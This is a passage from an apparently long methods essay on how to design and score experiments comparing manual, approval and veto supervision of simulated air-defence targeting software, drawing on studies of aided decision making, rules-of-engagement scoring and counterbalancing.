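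Douer and Meyer infer that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", since a person who adds no information barely affects the outcome. This is convincing for identification but less so for permission to attack, where the operator may know of a message from headquarters that never reached the software. Under the model, that message would be independent information, and the operator's share would be larger.

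A large share doesn't show that the operator makes good decisions. An operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would score 100%. In the invented example, reviewing only 70% of the flags raises the share of the final outcome that the software's verdict doesn't explain from 32% to about 46% under approval, but lowers it to about 25% under veto. The operator appears to contribute more under approval because of the flags nobody looked at. The measure is also an average over many engagements. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) offers two measures for a single past interaction, which an inquiry into one shoot-down could use.

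### What the model assumes

The prediction assumes that, for any given type of object, the operator's information is independent of the software's. If both use the same radar track, the same odd manoeuvre can fool both. If the operator in the example approved 60% of the false flags instead of 20%, full review would let through 4.8 wrongful engagements rather than 1.6.

The model also assumes that the operator knows how reliable the software is and combines its output optimally with the other evidence. Soldiers with a newly fielded system may have only the manufacturer's reliability figure, probably from tests in another place. The model treats sensitivities and target frequencies as constant, which excludes learning, fatigue and an enemy who changes tactics. It also has no time limits, so it cannot predict how many flags an operator will fail to review. Douer and Meyer acknowledge these limitations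 and list time pressure as future work.

A designer can still use the model as a benchmark for the best accuracy a given operator and aid could reach together. Experiments are needed to measure how close real people come to that benchmark.

### How people use a reliable aid

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested their predictions on 60 students. The students played factory inspectors, judging from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective while a red or green square showed an aid's verdict. The lengths of good and defective items overlapped more for half the students, so their ability to tell the items apart (d') was 1, compared with 2.3 for the other half. Every student worked with both a weak aid and a strong one.

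| Student's d' | Aid's d' | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Best possible joint d' | Achieved joint d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The model predicted the order of the four combinations correctly but was far off for weak students with a strong aid. These students should have left nearly everything to the aid, but they determined almost half of the outcome themselves. Their joint d' of 2.0 was below the aid's own 2.3, so they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the coloured square. In a second experiment with 30 students, the share was nearly the same, at 43%.

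The second experiment also included an equally sensitive aid with a much looser criterion, which wrongly flagged 65% of the good items. As predicted, the students relied on it far less, and their share rose to 85%. They responded almost optimally to its red signals but gave too little weight to its green ones, although 99% of the items it passed were good. If a weapon system flags too many objects as targets, operators might similarly distrust it even about the objects it doesn't flag.

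Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, found a similar shortfall with an aid that was right 93% of the time, equivalent to a d' of 3. Across three experiments, 113 participants judged whether blue or orange was more common in images made of dots of the two colours, mixed at about 52 to 48. They knew the aid's accuracy and did the task with and without the aid. The researchers compared the results with seven statistical models of how two decision-makers might combine their judgments.

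The aid raised participants' d' by 0.54 on average. An operator who adjusted the criterion optimally after each verdict, as in Douer and Meyer's model, would have reached a d' 0.69 higher than the aided participants did. Even the simple rule of leaving every decision to the more sensitive of the two, participant or aid, would have given a d' 0.29 higher than theirs. With the aid, participants were right about 90% of the time, less often than the aid alone. Neither a points system nor a confidence rating for each of the aid's verdicts made a detectable difference.

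Participants moved their criterion in the right direction after each verdict from the aid, but only about half as far as they should have (c shifted to about −0.5 or +0.6, while the best values were −1.2 and +1.2). Another explanation fits the data almost as well: when people disagreed with the aid, they deferred to it at random, each at their own rate. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the criterion-shift explanation because random deferral requires people to have no common tendency. The difference matters for weapons because operators who shift their criterion overrule the software mainly when their own evidence is strong, whereas operators who defer at random are as likely to overrule it when their evidence is weak.

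In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants were 70% accurate in a first block without an automated target recognition aid and 81–82% accurate with one. In a second unaided block, they reached 84%. Without that second block, the improvement would have appeared to come from the aid, though practice could explain it.

The size of the shortfall probably depends on the task. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, when the task was hard, people relied more on an aid and valid cues made their processing more efficient. This gain was less apparent when reliable, unreliable and absent aids alternated at random, so operators may need a stable aid to learn how much to trust it.

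These results suggest lowering the forecast in the worked example, which gives the software and operator together a d' of about 3.1 when every flag is reviewed, compared with about 2.5 for each alone. Bartlett and McCarley propose a rougher rule for predicting aided sensitivity, which treats people as if they defer to the aid as often as it is right. For an operator who favours neither answer, the rule gives a d' of about 2.6, hardly better than the software alone. It comes from a task with coloured dots and didn't reproduce people's criteria even there, so it can only serve as a cautious lower estimate alongside the ideal one.

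In both laboratory tasks, participants had to answer on every trial, so nothing was decided by default. They fell short of ideal performance mainly because they gave a good aid too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. A veto could help such operators if its default made them interfere less with software that is better than they are, but the system would also carry out the software's mistakes whenever they didn't intervene.

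## Writing scenarios and scoring compliance with the rules of engagement

In the experiments with rectangles and coloured dots, every item had one correct answer. Each aircraft in a scenario needs two correct answers, one for its identity and one for whether the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. The experimenter has to set both before the first participant starts, or the scores will depend on how each mission happened to turn out.

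Many weapon experiments specify only the target's identity. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a simulated drone visited places that held either enemies or civilian allies. At every place, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each. They had to kill the enemies and spare the civilians. Every enemy was therefore a permissible target, and the only possible mistake was misidentification.

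### A decision table for the rules

Real rules of engagement contain phrases such as "hostile intent" that two officers may read differently. To score compliance, the experimenter rewrites each rule as a test that anyone can apply to the evidence on the screen. A rule card for the air-defence battery might look like this:

| Rule | Test in the simulator |
|---|---|
| Positive identification | The aircraft sends no valid transponder code and matches no flight plan |
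| Hostile act or intent | It has fired, or it is descending straight towards the base |
| Protected area | At the moment of firing it is outside the civil corridor and more than 5 kilometres from the hospital |
| Permission | The latest message from headquarters allows attacks in that sector |
| Procedure | The operator has sent two radio warnings, unless the aircraft has already fired |

The operator may attack only if the aircraft passes the first four tests, and must attack if it has also already fired. These tests are cruder than any military's actual rules, but two people looking at the same screen will reach the same answer.

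Each test has to apply to a single engagement. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes an invented test case for an autonomous weapon and turns part of its rules into a requirement that the classifier be at least 88% accurate on known targets. A commander could use that figure to decide whether to deploy the weapon, but not to determine whether a particular attack was allowed.

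Crossing "enemy or not" with "attack permitted or not" gives four situations:

| Situation | Enemy? | Permitted? | If the battery attacks | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bomber has fired on the base, in a sector that headquarters has released | Yes | Yes | Correct engagement | Missed engagement and rule violation |
| A bomber is heading for the base, 3 kilometres from the hospital | Yes | No | Accurate identification, but a wrongful engagement and a rule violation | Correct |
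| An airliner with a dead radio, a failed transponder and no flight plan on file is descending towards the base | No | Yes | Wrongful engagement, no violation | Correct |
| An airliner with a working transponder is in the civil corridor | No | No | Wrongful engagement and rule violation | Correct |

Whether an attack broke the rules depends on what the operator could have known when the review window closed, so shooting down the airliner with the failed transponder after two warnings does not break them. A report should count attacks on non-enemies separately from forbidden attacks on enemies, because better sensors might prevent the first kind but would not prevent the second.

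Scoring by identity alone can rank operators in the wrong order. Suppose a mission contains 40 aircraft, 12 of them enemies, and the rules forbid attacking four of the enemies because they fly close to the hospital. One operator attacks all 12 enemies and nothing else, while another attacks only the eight that the rules allow. Scored by identity, the first operator has a hit rate of 100% and the second 67%, with no false alarms for either, even though the first broke the rules four times. Treating only the eight permitted enemies as targets when calculating hits, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion corrects this.

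*To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Camacho, Bolton and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot study in which 14 students, officer cadets and soldiers decided in 54 short trials whether to fire on robots and drones. They received advice from a human, a robot or a computer voice, and the advice was sometimes wrong. Participants identified the enemy correctly in 98–100% of cases but engaged correctly in only 93–97%. One soldier recognised an enemy and shot it although it was unarmed, which made the shot improper. Some soldiers said aloud that they should not shoot and then did. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few participants.

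An operator who attacks the bomber near the hospital may have forgotten the protected area, misread the map or never looked, and the experimenter has to ask to find out which. But asking during the mission would make operators with a veto examine aircraft they might otherwise have ignored, which would remove part of the difference between approval and veto that the experiment is testing. It's safer to replay a sample of aircraft after the mission and ask what the operator thought each one was, even though memories will have faded a little.

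Another way to separate identification from compliance is to show the same radar picture under two rules. Under "weapons tight", air defenders may fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile, while under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) describes a US Army pilot questionnaire that asked ten soldiers how confident an AI would have to be, under each rule, before they acted on its report. A questionnaire records only what soldiers say they would do, but an experimenter could show operators the same unidentified aircraft in a simulator, once under each rule, and see whether their decisions change.

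### Agreeing on the right answer

The designer decides what each aircraft is, but whether an operator should attack it is a matter of judgment. One designer's opinion is not a strong basis for marking a professional's decision wrong, so experimenters usually ask experts which decision is right.

Suppose eight experienced air-defence officers review each planned aircraft. They see the rule card and the screen as it will look when the window closes, but not the aircraft's true identity, since knowing that it was an airliner would make holding fire look obvious. Each officer decides alone, then they discuss the case and vote again. The experimenter keeps both sets of votes because a persuasive senior officer can produce agreement that didn't exist before the discussion. If at least seven of the eight agree, the case counts as clear.

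*Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* (Verdiesen and Dignum, 2022) used a similar sequence. Experts ranked the possible responses of an armed drone that detects a threat to soldiers clearing a road, including asking permission to attack and attacking automatically. They then discussed the values at stake and ranked the responses again. Only 12 of the 14 experts produced usable data, partly because one had finished the questionnaire before the discussion. Locking the second vote until the discussion ends would prevent this. The method is a good model for running a panel, but it wouldn't by itself yield a scoring key, because the panels judged which responses were acceptable and the method aims at mutual understanding rather than consensus.

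People can agree on the right answer even when the evidence is ambiguous. If an aircraft's transponder sends a valid code only intermittently, the aircraft fails the identification test on the rules-of-engagement card, and the right answer is to hold fire however threatening it looks. Every mission should include such cases, because they show whether operators follow the rule when they are tempted to fire.

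Other cases will divide the experts. It is better to keep these contested aircraft in the mission, leave them out of the counts of wrongful and missed engagements, and report what share of them the battery attacked in each mode. If it attacked 30% under approval and 50% under veto, the mode changed what happened in doubtful cases, though nobody can say which figure is better. If the contested cases were scored by majority answer, and five experts would hold fire while three would attack, a participant who attacked would be marked wrong for agreeing with three professionals. Partial credit, 5/8 for holding and 3/8 for attacking, is fairer but hard to interpret once averaged. The experimenter can still repeat the main analysis with the majority answers to see whether the conclusion holds.

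Two Norwegian experiments had experts score decisions about force. In *Leading From Higher Headquarters*, Mattingsdal and Espevik (2025) gave 102 police and military leaders 36 simulated missions, half in peacetime and half in war. For each mission, the leaders assigned troops, set the level of force and chose a priority. Two senior officers who did not know the purpose of the study rated the decisions on a five-point scale, using criteria that included necessity, proportionality and the distinction between combatants and others. Their agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. *From peacetime to war* (Mattingsdal, Aandal and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of 69 pairs of commanders, reported agreement of 0.80.

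This is good agreement for such complex judgments, but the scores are too broad to measure compliance. The 2025 rating combines troops, force and priority, so sensible priorities could offset poor guidance on force in a leader's score. In the 2023 study, the researchers averaged the two experts' ratings whenever they differed, so a case rated 2 by one expert and 6 by the other would get the same score as a case both rated 4. Pairs could also refuse a mission and still score highly, but the researchers did not record their reasons, so a refusal on legal grounds cannot be distinguished from one due to a shortage of troops.

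Narrower questions don't guarantee agreement either. In *Normative performance measurement in simulated air combat*, Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) had observers score how well pilots followed prescribed tactics and procedures. The observers accurately identified the tasks that a procedure covered but agreed only moderately on the scores. Splitting a procedure into yes-or-no steps that the simulator can log, such as whether the operator sent a second warning, leaves much less room for disagreement.

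### Commission, omission and skipped procedure

A violation *by commission* is an attack that the rules forbid, and a violation *by omission* is a failure to do something they require, such as attacking a bomber that has fired on the base. A *skipped procedure* is a step left out of an attack that the rules otherwise allowed, such as sending the warnings before firing. A single total of all three would not show whether a supervision mode makes operators reckless, slow or careless.

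Violations by omission are the hardest to score, as the US Navy found in its research programme on tactical decision making under stress. The Navy began the programme after its cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1994) describes ten pilot sessions in which teams ran the simulated command centre of a warship in the Persian Gulf. Aircraft of uncertain origin approached the ship, ignored its warnings and eventually flew away. The researchers designed the scenarios to have no right or wrong outcome, so they looked for errors in how the teams reached their decisions.

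Expert observers recorded 148 errors. Only nine were failures to take an action that the rules of engagement called for. Another 14 involved warnings, ten of them late, two premature and two at the wrong level. In the largest group, 33 errors, the team lost track of the tactical situation. Most of the errors therefore arose before anyone had to apply a rule about force, and a study that scores only the final decision would not show where they began.

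Hutchins and Kowalski also describe an omission that nobody can fairly score. A captain who is unsure about an approaching aircraft can turn the ship and see whether the aircraft follows. Only one team tried this, although the researchers thought it would have worked very well. They concluded that they could not mark the other teams down, because no rule required the turn. Experimenters can count an omission only when the rule card uses the word "must" and sets a deadline.

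The same problem arose in the programme's later experiment. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested a new display on eight expert teams, each of which worked through two scenarios with it and two without. Experts used the rules of engagement to score whether a team warned threatening aircraft at the right times, illuminated them with fire-control radar (which signals readiness to shoot) and took defensive actions. With the display, teams were significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, but the numbers of warnings and illuminations did not change.

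Several of the experts doubted that warnings and illuminations measured anything useful here. Both are provocative, and a commander who has correctly judged an aircraft harmless may have good reason to withhold them. A low score could therefore reflect either neglect or a better understanding of the situation. The score for defensive actions can mislead too, because a team that fires too readily may also be quick to defend itself. Researchers who use it need to report wrongful engagements alongside it.

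An experiment that compares approval with veto should distinguish violations the operator ordered from those that went through by default. If the software recommends attacking the bomber near the hospital and the operator presses nothing, under veto the battery attacks, which violates the rules even though the operator never chose to attack. The experimenter should therefore record what the battery did and what the operator pressed as separate variables.

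If the operator has to send the radio warnings, every unreviewed attack under veto will also go ahead without a warning, so one lapse counts as two violations. Letting the software send the warnings in every condition avoids this, but the experiment then no longer tests whether operators remember them. A report should give both the total number of violations and the rate per attack, because the two can rank the conditions differently. If operators skip the warnings in 2 of 10 attacks under approval and 3 of 20 under veto, veto has more violations in total (3 against 2) but fewer per attack (15% against 20%).

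A scoring sheet should not let good performance elsewhere offset a disastrous error either. CRESST, an educational assessment centre, built a tool with the Navy for rating the officers who direct a ship's weapons. Evaluators score the officer's responses across air, surface and undersea warfare, and record "single point failures" such as friendly fire separately.

No published experiment appears to compare how well operators comply with rules of engagement under approval and under veto. Morrison and colleagues compared displays, and Camacho and colleagues compared sources of advice. The Norwegian researchers looked at which leaders, or pairs of leaders, performed best. Their scoring methods can all be reused, but none of their results show whether requiring approval prevents violations.

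### Building missions that are equally hard

Real operators see far more harmless traffic than targets. Hutchins and Kowalski put the normal background in the Persian Gulf at 120 to 180 contacts at a time. If a simulator shows ten aircraft and half are enemies, participants learn to expect an attack. The high share of enemies also makes veto look better, as the worked example showed. *Developing scenarios that evoke shoot/don't-shoot errors* (2021) analyzed simulated shooting exercises for military training and found that the ratio of hostile to non-hostile people and the type of scenario were among the factors that predicted whether a shooter would cause an unintended casualty.

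If the share of aircraft that the operator should attack were fully realistic, the experiment would produce almost no data on missed engagements. One compromise is to show 150 airliners and cargo planes that never open a review window and 40 aircraft that do, eight of which the operator should attack. The experimenter should keep both proportions, 8 in 40 and 8 in 190, the same in every condition and report them.

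Operators must have too little time to review every aircraft comfortably, or the experiment will test very little. In Camacho and colleagues' study, all participants finished within the 20 seconds allowed, and the researchers concluded that time was not a useful measure there. By contrast, *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, gave participants up to seven seconds to choose one of several actions or reject them all. The best way to find the right time pressure is to pilot several loads, as in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), which measured true and false positive rates with 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects to classify.

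The researchers in that study discarded participants who completed less than 55% of their tasks, which left 18 of 28. This may be reasonable for estimating how accurately people classify what they look at, but an experiment comparing approval with veto can't do the same. That comparison depends on the aircraft that operators don't get to, so excluding the slowest participants would make approval and veto look more alike than they are.

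Participants who work under several conditions need a different mission for each, or they will remember the answers. The second mission can be a disguised copy of the first, with the map mirrored, the call signs changed and the harmless traffic reshuffled. It should keep the number of aircraft in each of the four situations, the moments at which several arrive together, and the evidence that reveals each software mistake. The copies may still differ in difficulty, because a hospital may be easier to overlook on the left of the map than on the right. A separate group can test for this by trying all versions in manual mode. If they get 82% right on one version and 74% on another, the eight-point gap is larger than the three-point advantage that the worked example predicted for veto. Rotating the versions between conditions, as Morrison and colleagues did with their four scenarios, spreads any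 remaining difference across the conditions.

Other people in the simulation can also make one mission harder than another. Hutchins and Kowalski found that support crews varied widely and sometimes hindered experienced commanders by passing on information late, so they decided to use trained confederates in those positions in later experiments. For a single operator at a battery, scripted messages from headquarters at fixed times serve the same purpose.

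The experimenter must also decide when a mission ends. *Identifying appropriate scenario termination rules for squad-level simulations of warfighter lethality* discusses ending at total victory, retreat or the exhaustion of resources, and notes that the choice affects how many casualties each side inflicts and suffers. If a mission stops when a bomber destroys the base, missions in a mode with more missed engagements will end sooner, and operators in that mode will meet fewer airliners that they could wrongly attack. Presenting the same 40 aircraft in every mission, even if the base is destroyed, looks odd to participants but keeps the counts comparable between modes.

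Some studies include a trial that nobody can get right. In *Don't blame me*, every action in the last of the ten trials led to a crash, because the researchers wanted all participants to experience at least one bad outcome before answering questions about responsibility. Such a trial can serve that purpose, but it should not count toward an accuracy score.

Finally, participants have to know the rules, or their violations will only show that they hadn't learned the rules. In *Identifying psychophysiological indices of expert vs. novice performance in deadly force judgment*, all participants, including police and military experts, had the same 45-minute training session, which covered concise rules on when to shoot. Hutchins and Kowalski recommended sending commanders the rules and background a week ahead, since a real crew would have weeks at sea to study them. A short written test on the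 rule card before the first mission would show who still needs help.

### Planting the software's mistakes

An operator's supervision only matters when the software makes a mistake, which good software rarely does. Experimenters therefore plant errors in the software's recommendations, and they have to choose what kind to plant, how many, and when.

Three kinds of software error are useful for the air-defence battery: recommending an attack on an airliner whose transponder works, recommending an attack on an enemy that the rules protect, and advising the operator to leave a dangerous enemy alone. Most of the errors should be of the first two kinds, because the default directly changes the outcome only after a recommendation to attack. The case of the enemy near the hospital is especially informative because the software has identified the enemy correctly, so operators who check only its identity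 will allow the attack.

Every seeded error must come with evidence that an attentive operator can find, such as a valid transponder code or a message from headquarters. The airliner with the failed transponder does not qualify, since nothing on the screen contradicts the software. Experimenters can test the evidence by having participants in a pilot study judge these aircraft manually, without a recommendation. The evidence is sufficient if they judge nine out of ten correctly. If they manage only five, later failures under approval or veto may be due more to the difficulty of the picture than to the type of supervision.

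Adding errors to each mission produces more data but makes the mission less realistic. Suppose the fielded software makes one mistake in 200 recommendations. At that rate, a mission with 40 aircraft would contain an error about once in five runs, and collecting 90 errors would take around 450 missions. With three errors in each mission, 30 missions are enough, but the software is wrong 7.5% of the time, 15 times as often as in the field, and participants will notice.

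People who expect mistakes check more carefully. Conversely, the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) call this the "automation conundrum" in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. A study in which the software errs often will therefore tend to overstate how many mistakes real supervisors catch. It might also distort the comparison between approval and veto, if people relax with a veto only when the software seems trustworthy. The review doesn't show how large the distortion is, because its 17 experiments concern how much automation reveals about its workings, not how often it fails.

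Experimenters can recover some of the realism through the timing of errors. Participants who see an error in the second minute learn to distrust everything that follows, but if the first error comes after 30 correct recommendations, they have had time to build up trust. The experimenter can leave the early part of the mission free of errors, vary the position of the first one between participants, and report separately how many people caught it. This first-error rate is the closest a short experiment comes to measuring how operators handle a rare failure in the field. Each person provides only one such observation, even when working under both modes, because participants are no longer unsuspecting after the first error.

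What participants are told about the software also matters. Camacho and colleagues told theirs that the directives might be incorrect, which is honest but encourages checking. Feedback has a similar effect, because an operator who sees an airliner destroyed will examine the next target closely. Giving everyone the same reliability figure in advance, and no results until the end, at least keeps these influences equal across modes. A stronger check is to run an additional group that encounters only one error, late in the experiment. If veto does better than approval when errors are frequent but worse when they are rare, the rare-error result is the better guide to how operators will perform with reliable weapons.

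### What to measure, and what each measure misses

No single number captures the quality of supervision, so a study should report at least these:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful engagements | Attacks on aircraft that the battery should have left alone, as a share of all such aircraft | Whether the operator chose the attack or the default caused it |
| Missed engagements | Legitimate targets that the battery failed to attack, as a share of all that it should have attacked | Whether the operator decided against an attack or ran out of time |
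| Sensitivity (d') and response criterion (c) | From the operator's own decisions on the aircraft reviewed | Everything that the operator did not review |
| Seeded errors caught | Wrong recommendations that the operator overrides in time, as a share of all those planted | Correct recommendations that the operator also overrides |
| Rule violations | Commission, omission and skipped procedure, each as a share of the opportunities for it | Attacks that obey the rules but hit an airliner |
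| Decision time | From the opening of the window to the last button press | Aircraft for which the operator presses nothing |
| Workload | NASA-TLX questionnaire after each mission | Short peaks, and the reason for a low score |
| Situation awareness | Questions about the current situation, or self-ratings | Whether the operator acts on what they know |

The share of seeded errors an operator catches means little without the share of correct recommendations the operator accepts. An operator who rejects every recommendation to attack will catch every seeded error that would have led to a wrongful engagement, but will also leave the base undefended. Sensitivity and criterion each combine the two shares, but they become unstable when a participant sees only a few targets.

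Measures with similar names can also assess different things. In *Measuring Lethal Force Performance in the Lab*, participants fired simulated weapons, and the researchers used the hit rate to assess shooting accuracy and the false-alarm rate to assess decisions. A low hit rate in that study could therefore result from poor aim. The simulated battery aims automatically, so its hit rate reflects only the decision to attack.

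Decision times are hard to compare between approval and veto. Under veto, operators who agree with the software can skip the button press, so the recorded times come disproportionately from disagreements. A fast response may reflect skill or a habit of pressing "attack" without reading. It also helps to know whether the operator looked at the evidence. If each piece of evidence opens only on a click, the simulator can record which aircraft the operator examined. These records give the share of flags reviewed, which the earlier forecast depended on. The extra clicks take time, so they must be the same in every condition. An eye tracker avoids the extra clicks but can't show whether the operator understood the evidence.

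People rate six things on the NASA-TLX: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. A lower score under veto might mean that the operator had time to study the doubtful aircraft or had stopped paying attention. Researchers can tell which only from the accuracy measures. Separate ratings are more informative than the total, and researchers need to report them carefully. For example, Camacho and colleagues report in one place that the robot's advice produced the lowest workload and in another that it produced the highest.

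Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. One way to measure it is to freeze the simulation and ask participants questions, such as which aircraft are descending. Camacho and colleagues rejected this method because pauses would have relieved the stress. They instead used SART, a questionnaire in which people rate their own awareness. They acknowledge that SART has validity problems, and its parts were too closely correlated to explain the differences they found. People also have difficulty reporting important things they have missed.

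Morrison and colleagues measured awareness by asking each team at set times which contacts mattered most and comparing the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the new display named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the scenario, but not towards the end, when the threats may have become obvious. The same questions would suit a study of approval and veto, but each one prompts an operator whose attention has drifted to look at the screen again. Leaving the questions out of some missions would show how much they change the results.

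## Assigning participants and analysing the results

The experimenter can have each operator work under all three supervision modes (manual control, approval and veto) in turn, which is a *within-participant* design, or under only one of them, which is a *between-participant* design. The choice affects how many people the study needs and which analysis is correct.

### One mode per person or all three

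Some operators read a radar picture much better than others. If each operator works under only one mode, the better ones may end up in the approval group by chance and make approval look better than it is. Experimenters can remove differences in general skill by having every operator work under every mode and comparing each operator's results under veto with their own results under approval.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, reanalysed a survey in which 453 people rated their support for government spending on both "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", in random order. The estimated effect of the wording had a *standard error* (the typical size of an estimate's chance error) of 0.070 points on a three-point scale using only each person's first answer, and 0.033 using both answers. Getting the same precision from first answers alone would have taken more than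 four times as many people.

Testing each operator in both the approval and veto conditions introduces order effects. *A multi-mechanism partial counterbalancing approach* (van der Linde, 2026) divides these into practice, fatigue and carry-over (the influence of one condition on the next). *Within-Subjects Designs* (Greenwald, 1976) also lists sensitization, where experiencing several conditions alerts people to what the experimenter is varying. But Greenwald points out that experiencing only one condition is also a context. That context may be more realistic for weapon operators, since a crew in service would probably use the same mode for months.

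Carry-over does the most damage when it differs between the two orders. Suppose operators under approval learn to open the evidence for every flagged aircraft, and those who then switch to veto keep some of this habit. Operators who start with veto never had it. Their catch rates for seeded errors might be:

| | First session | Second session, after the other mode |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 80% | 80% |
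| Veto | 70% | 76% |

If the true advantage of approval is 10 percentage points but carry-over from the first session reduces it to 4 in the second, the average across the two sessions is 7. Having half the operators start with approval and half with veto does not remove this error. *Can Adults Accurately Judge Child Weight Status?* calls the problem asymmetric transfer, in which people carry a strategy from one condition into another where it doesn't fit, and gives it as the reason for using separate groups. In *The influence of error detection and error significance*, the researchers expected that people told to judge their own accuracy would stay attentive after the instruction ended, so they always put the condition without the instruction first. This order avoids the carry-over, but the effect of the condition can't be separated from the effect of time on the task.

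If the second-session difference exceeds the first-session difference by some gap, the average of the two is wrong by half that gap. Carry-over that is equally large in both orders does not bias the average. Researchers often test for a gap and combine the sessions when the test finds nothing, but Liu and Zhang show that this test is too weak to rely on. In the welfare survey, the first answers alone had an 80% chance of revealing a wording effect of 0.20 points, but a carry-over gap had to reach 0.34 points for the test to have the same chance of detecting it. Letting the test decide whether to combine the sessions also makes the reported intervals less reliable. Intervals that should contain the true effect 95% of the time did so 92% of the time without any gap, and only 43% of the time with a gap of 0.19 points.

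They recommend arguing from the task that the gap should be small, and reporting how large it would have to be to overturn the result. If *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, that size is

2 × (1 − 1.96 ÷ t) × estimate

If the estimated effect is 7 points with a t of 4, the advantage in the second session would have to exceed the advantage in the first by about 7 points before the result stopped being significant. In eight reviewed papers, this gap averaged 35% of the effect, and it would have had to reach 117% to overturn the result. However, those papers mostly concern political attitudes, and people answering survey questions have little strategy to carry over from one session to the next.

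Weapon operators also carry their opinion of the software from one mode to the next, so someone who has caught one seeded error will probably stay suspicious when the mode changes. *Learning From the Slips of Others* describes a "first failure effect", in which the first failure people see strongly anchors how they use the automation afterwards. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, trust depended on the automation's initial reliability and did not follow later changes.

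Researchers with enough time can run both designs. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) first used separate groups, so that trying one system would not affect how people judged another, and then ran a second experiment in which each person used both systems, to gain statistical power. Researchers with time for only one experiment can reasonably put every operator through every mode in separate sessions and commit in advance to also reporting the first session on its own. The first session is a valid between-participant experiment that requires no extra data collection, though its results will be imprecise in a small study.

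### Why not switch modes with every aircraft?

An experimenter could also choose the mode at random for each aircraft. This gives many comparisons per person, but it assumes that an operator's decision on one aircraft doesn't depend on the mode used for the others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question this assumption using a trial in Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a computer's risk score only for defendants with even case numbers. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently might ignore a score that is missing half the time but use one that is always there. In their models, people also become less likely to follow advice if the software raises too many alarms or makes too many mistakes.

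Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with behaviour that changes through repeated use. They also calculated the resulting error for a case where the software is right 90% of the time and long exposure makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. In that case, a long trial that offers assistance on a random half of decisions understates the benefit of full-time assistance by 8 percentage points, because its participants get only half the exposure.

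An alternative to random switching is a "stepped double wedge", in which some people always have the assistance, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. Experimenters can then separate the effect of first using the aid from the effect of getting used to it, and see whether people have lost skill when the aid is removed. In simulations of growing automation bias with an exposure effect of 20 points, this design estimated the overall benefit more accurately than random switching only with about 175 or more decision-makers. With weaker effects, it needed hundreds or thousands. For a weapon experiment with 30 operators, keeping one mode for a whole mission is the better choice.

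### Balancing the order

*Counterbalancing* means varying the order in which operators use the modes, so that no mode always benefits from practice or suffers from fatigue. Three modes have six possible orders. If equal numbers of operators are assigned to each order, every mode comes first, second and third, and follows each of the others, equally often. The driving experiment in *Adaptive automation* used all six orders for manual steering and two kinds of automation. It had 31 participants, so one order had an extra person.

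Using only three orders (manual–approval–veto, approval–veto–manual and veto–manual–approval) also puts each mode in each position once. But veto then directly follows approval twice, and approval never directly follows veto. A *Williams design*, which *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* used for sentences, avoids this by having each mode directly follow every other mode equally often. For three modes, that requires the six orders. The experimenter also has to rotate the mission versions. Combining six orders with three rotations takes 18 operators, so the sample should be a multiple of 18.

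With more conditions, complete balance is impossible. van der Linde tested 18 hardware and game settings on 170 players of the shooting game Counter-Strike, and combined partial remedies such as rotating the categories of settings and reversing the sequence for half the players. In a pilot study, players tired over six ten-minute rounds, yet got more kills with the settings they tried later. The main study therefore used three rounds per session, with at least a week between sessions. Players then performed no differently at the first testing position than at later ones on any of five measures, but a few effects on kills and deaths lost significance once the analysis took order into account, so even carefully counterbalanced experiments need to check their data for order effects.

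### Training to a standard and planning ahead

Practice effects are smaller if operators have stopped improving before the scored missions begin. Training operators to a standard achieves this better than training them all for the same time, which leaves slow learners still improving. For example, operators could repeat manual practice missions until they handle at least 85% of aircraft correctly in two missions in a row. The experimenter should assign operators to modes or orders only after they pass, because people who drop out during training could otherwise leave the groups unequal.

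The experimenter should also write down the analysis plan before seeing any results, preferably in a public registry. The plan should name one main outcome, the comparison that tests it, the number of participants and the rules for excluding people. The scoring table above lists eight kinds of measure. If the mode had no effect and each measure had an independent 5% chance of producing a "significant" result anyway, there would be a 34% chance of at least one such result.

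Experimenters should exclude operators only for reasons the mode can't influence, such as a simulator crash. An operator who falls asleep during a veto mission has to stay in the analysis, because veto may have caused it. If the experimenter believes that some exclusions are unavoidable, the paper should report how many there were under each mode and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

### A worked analysis of variance

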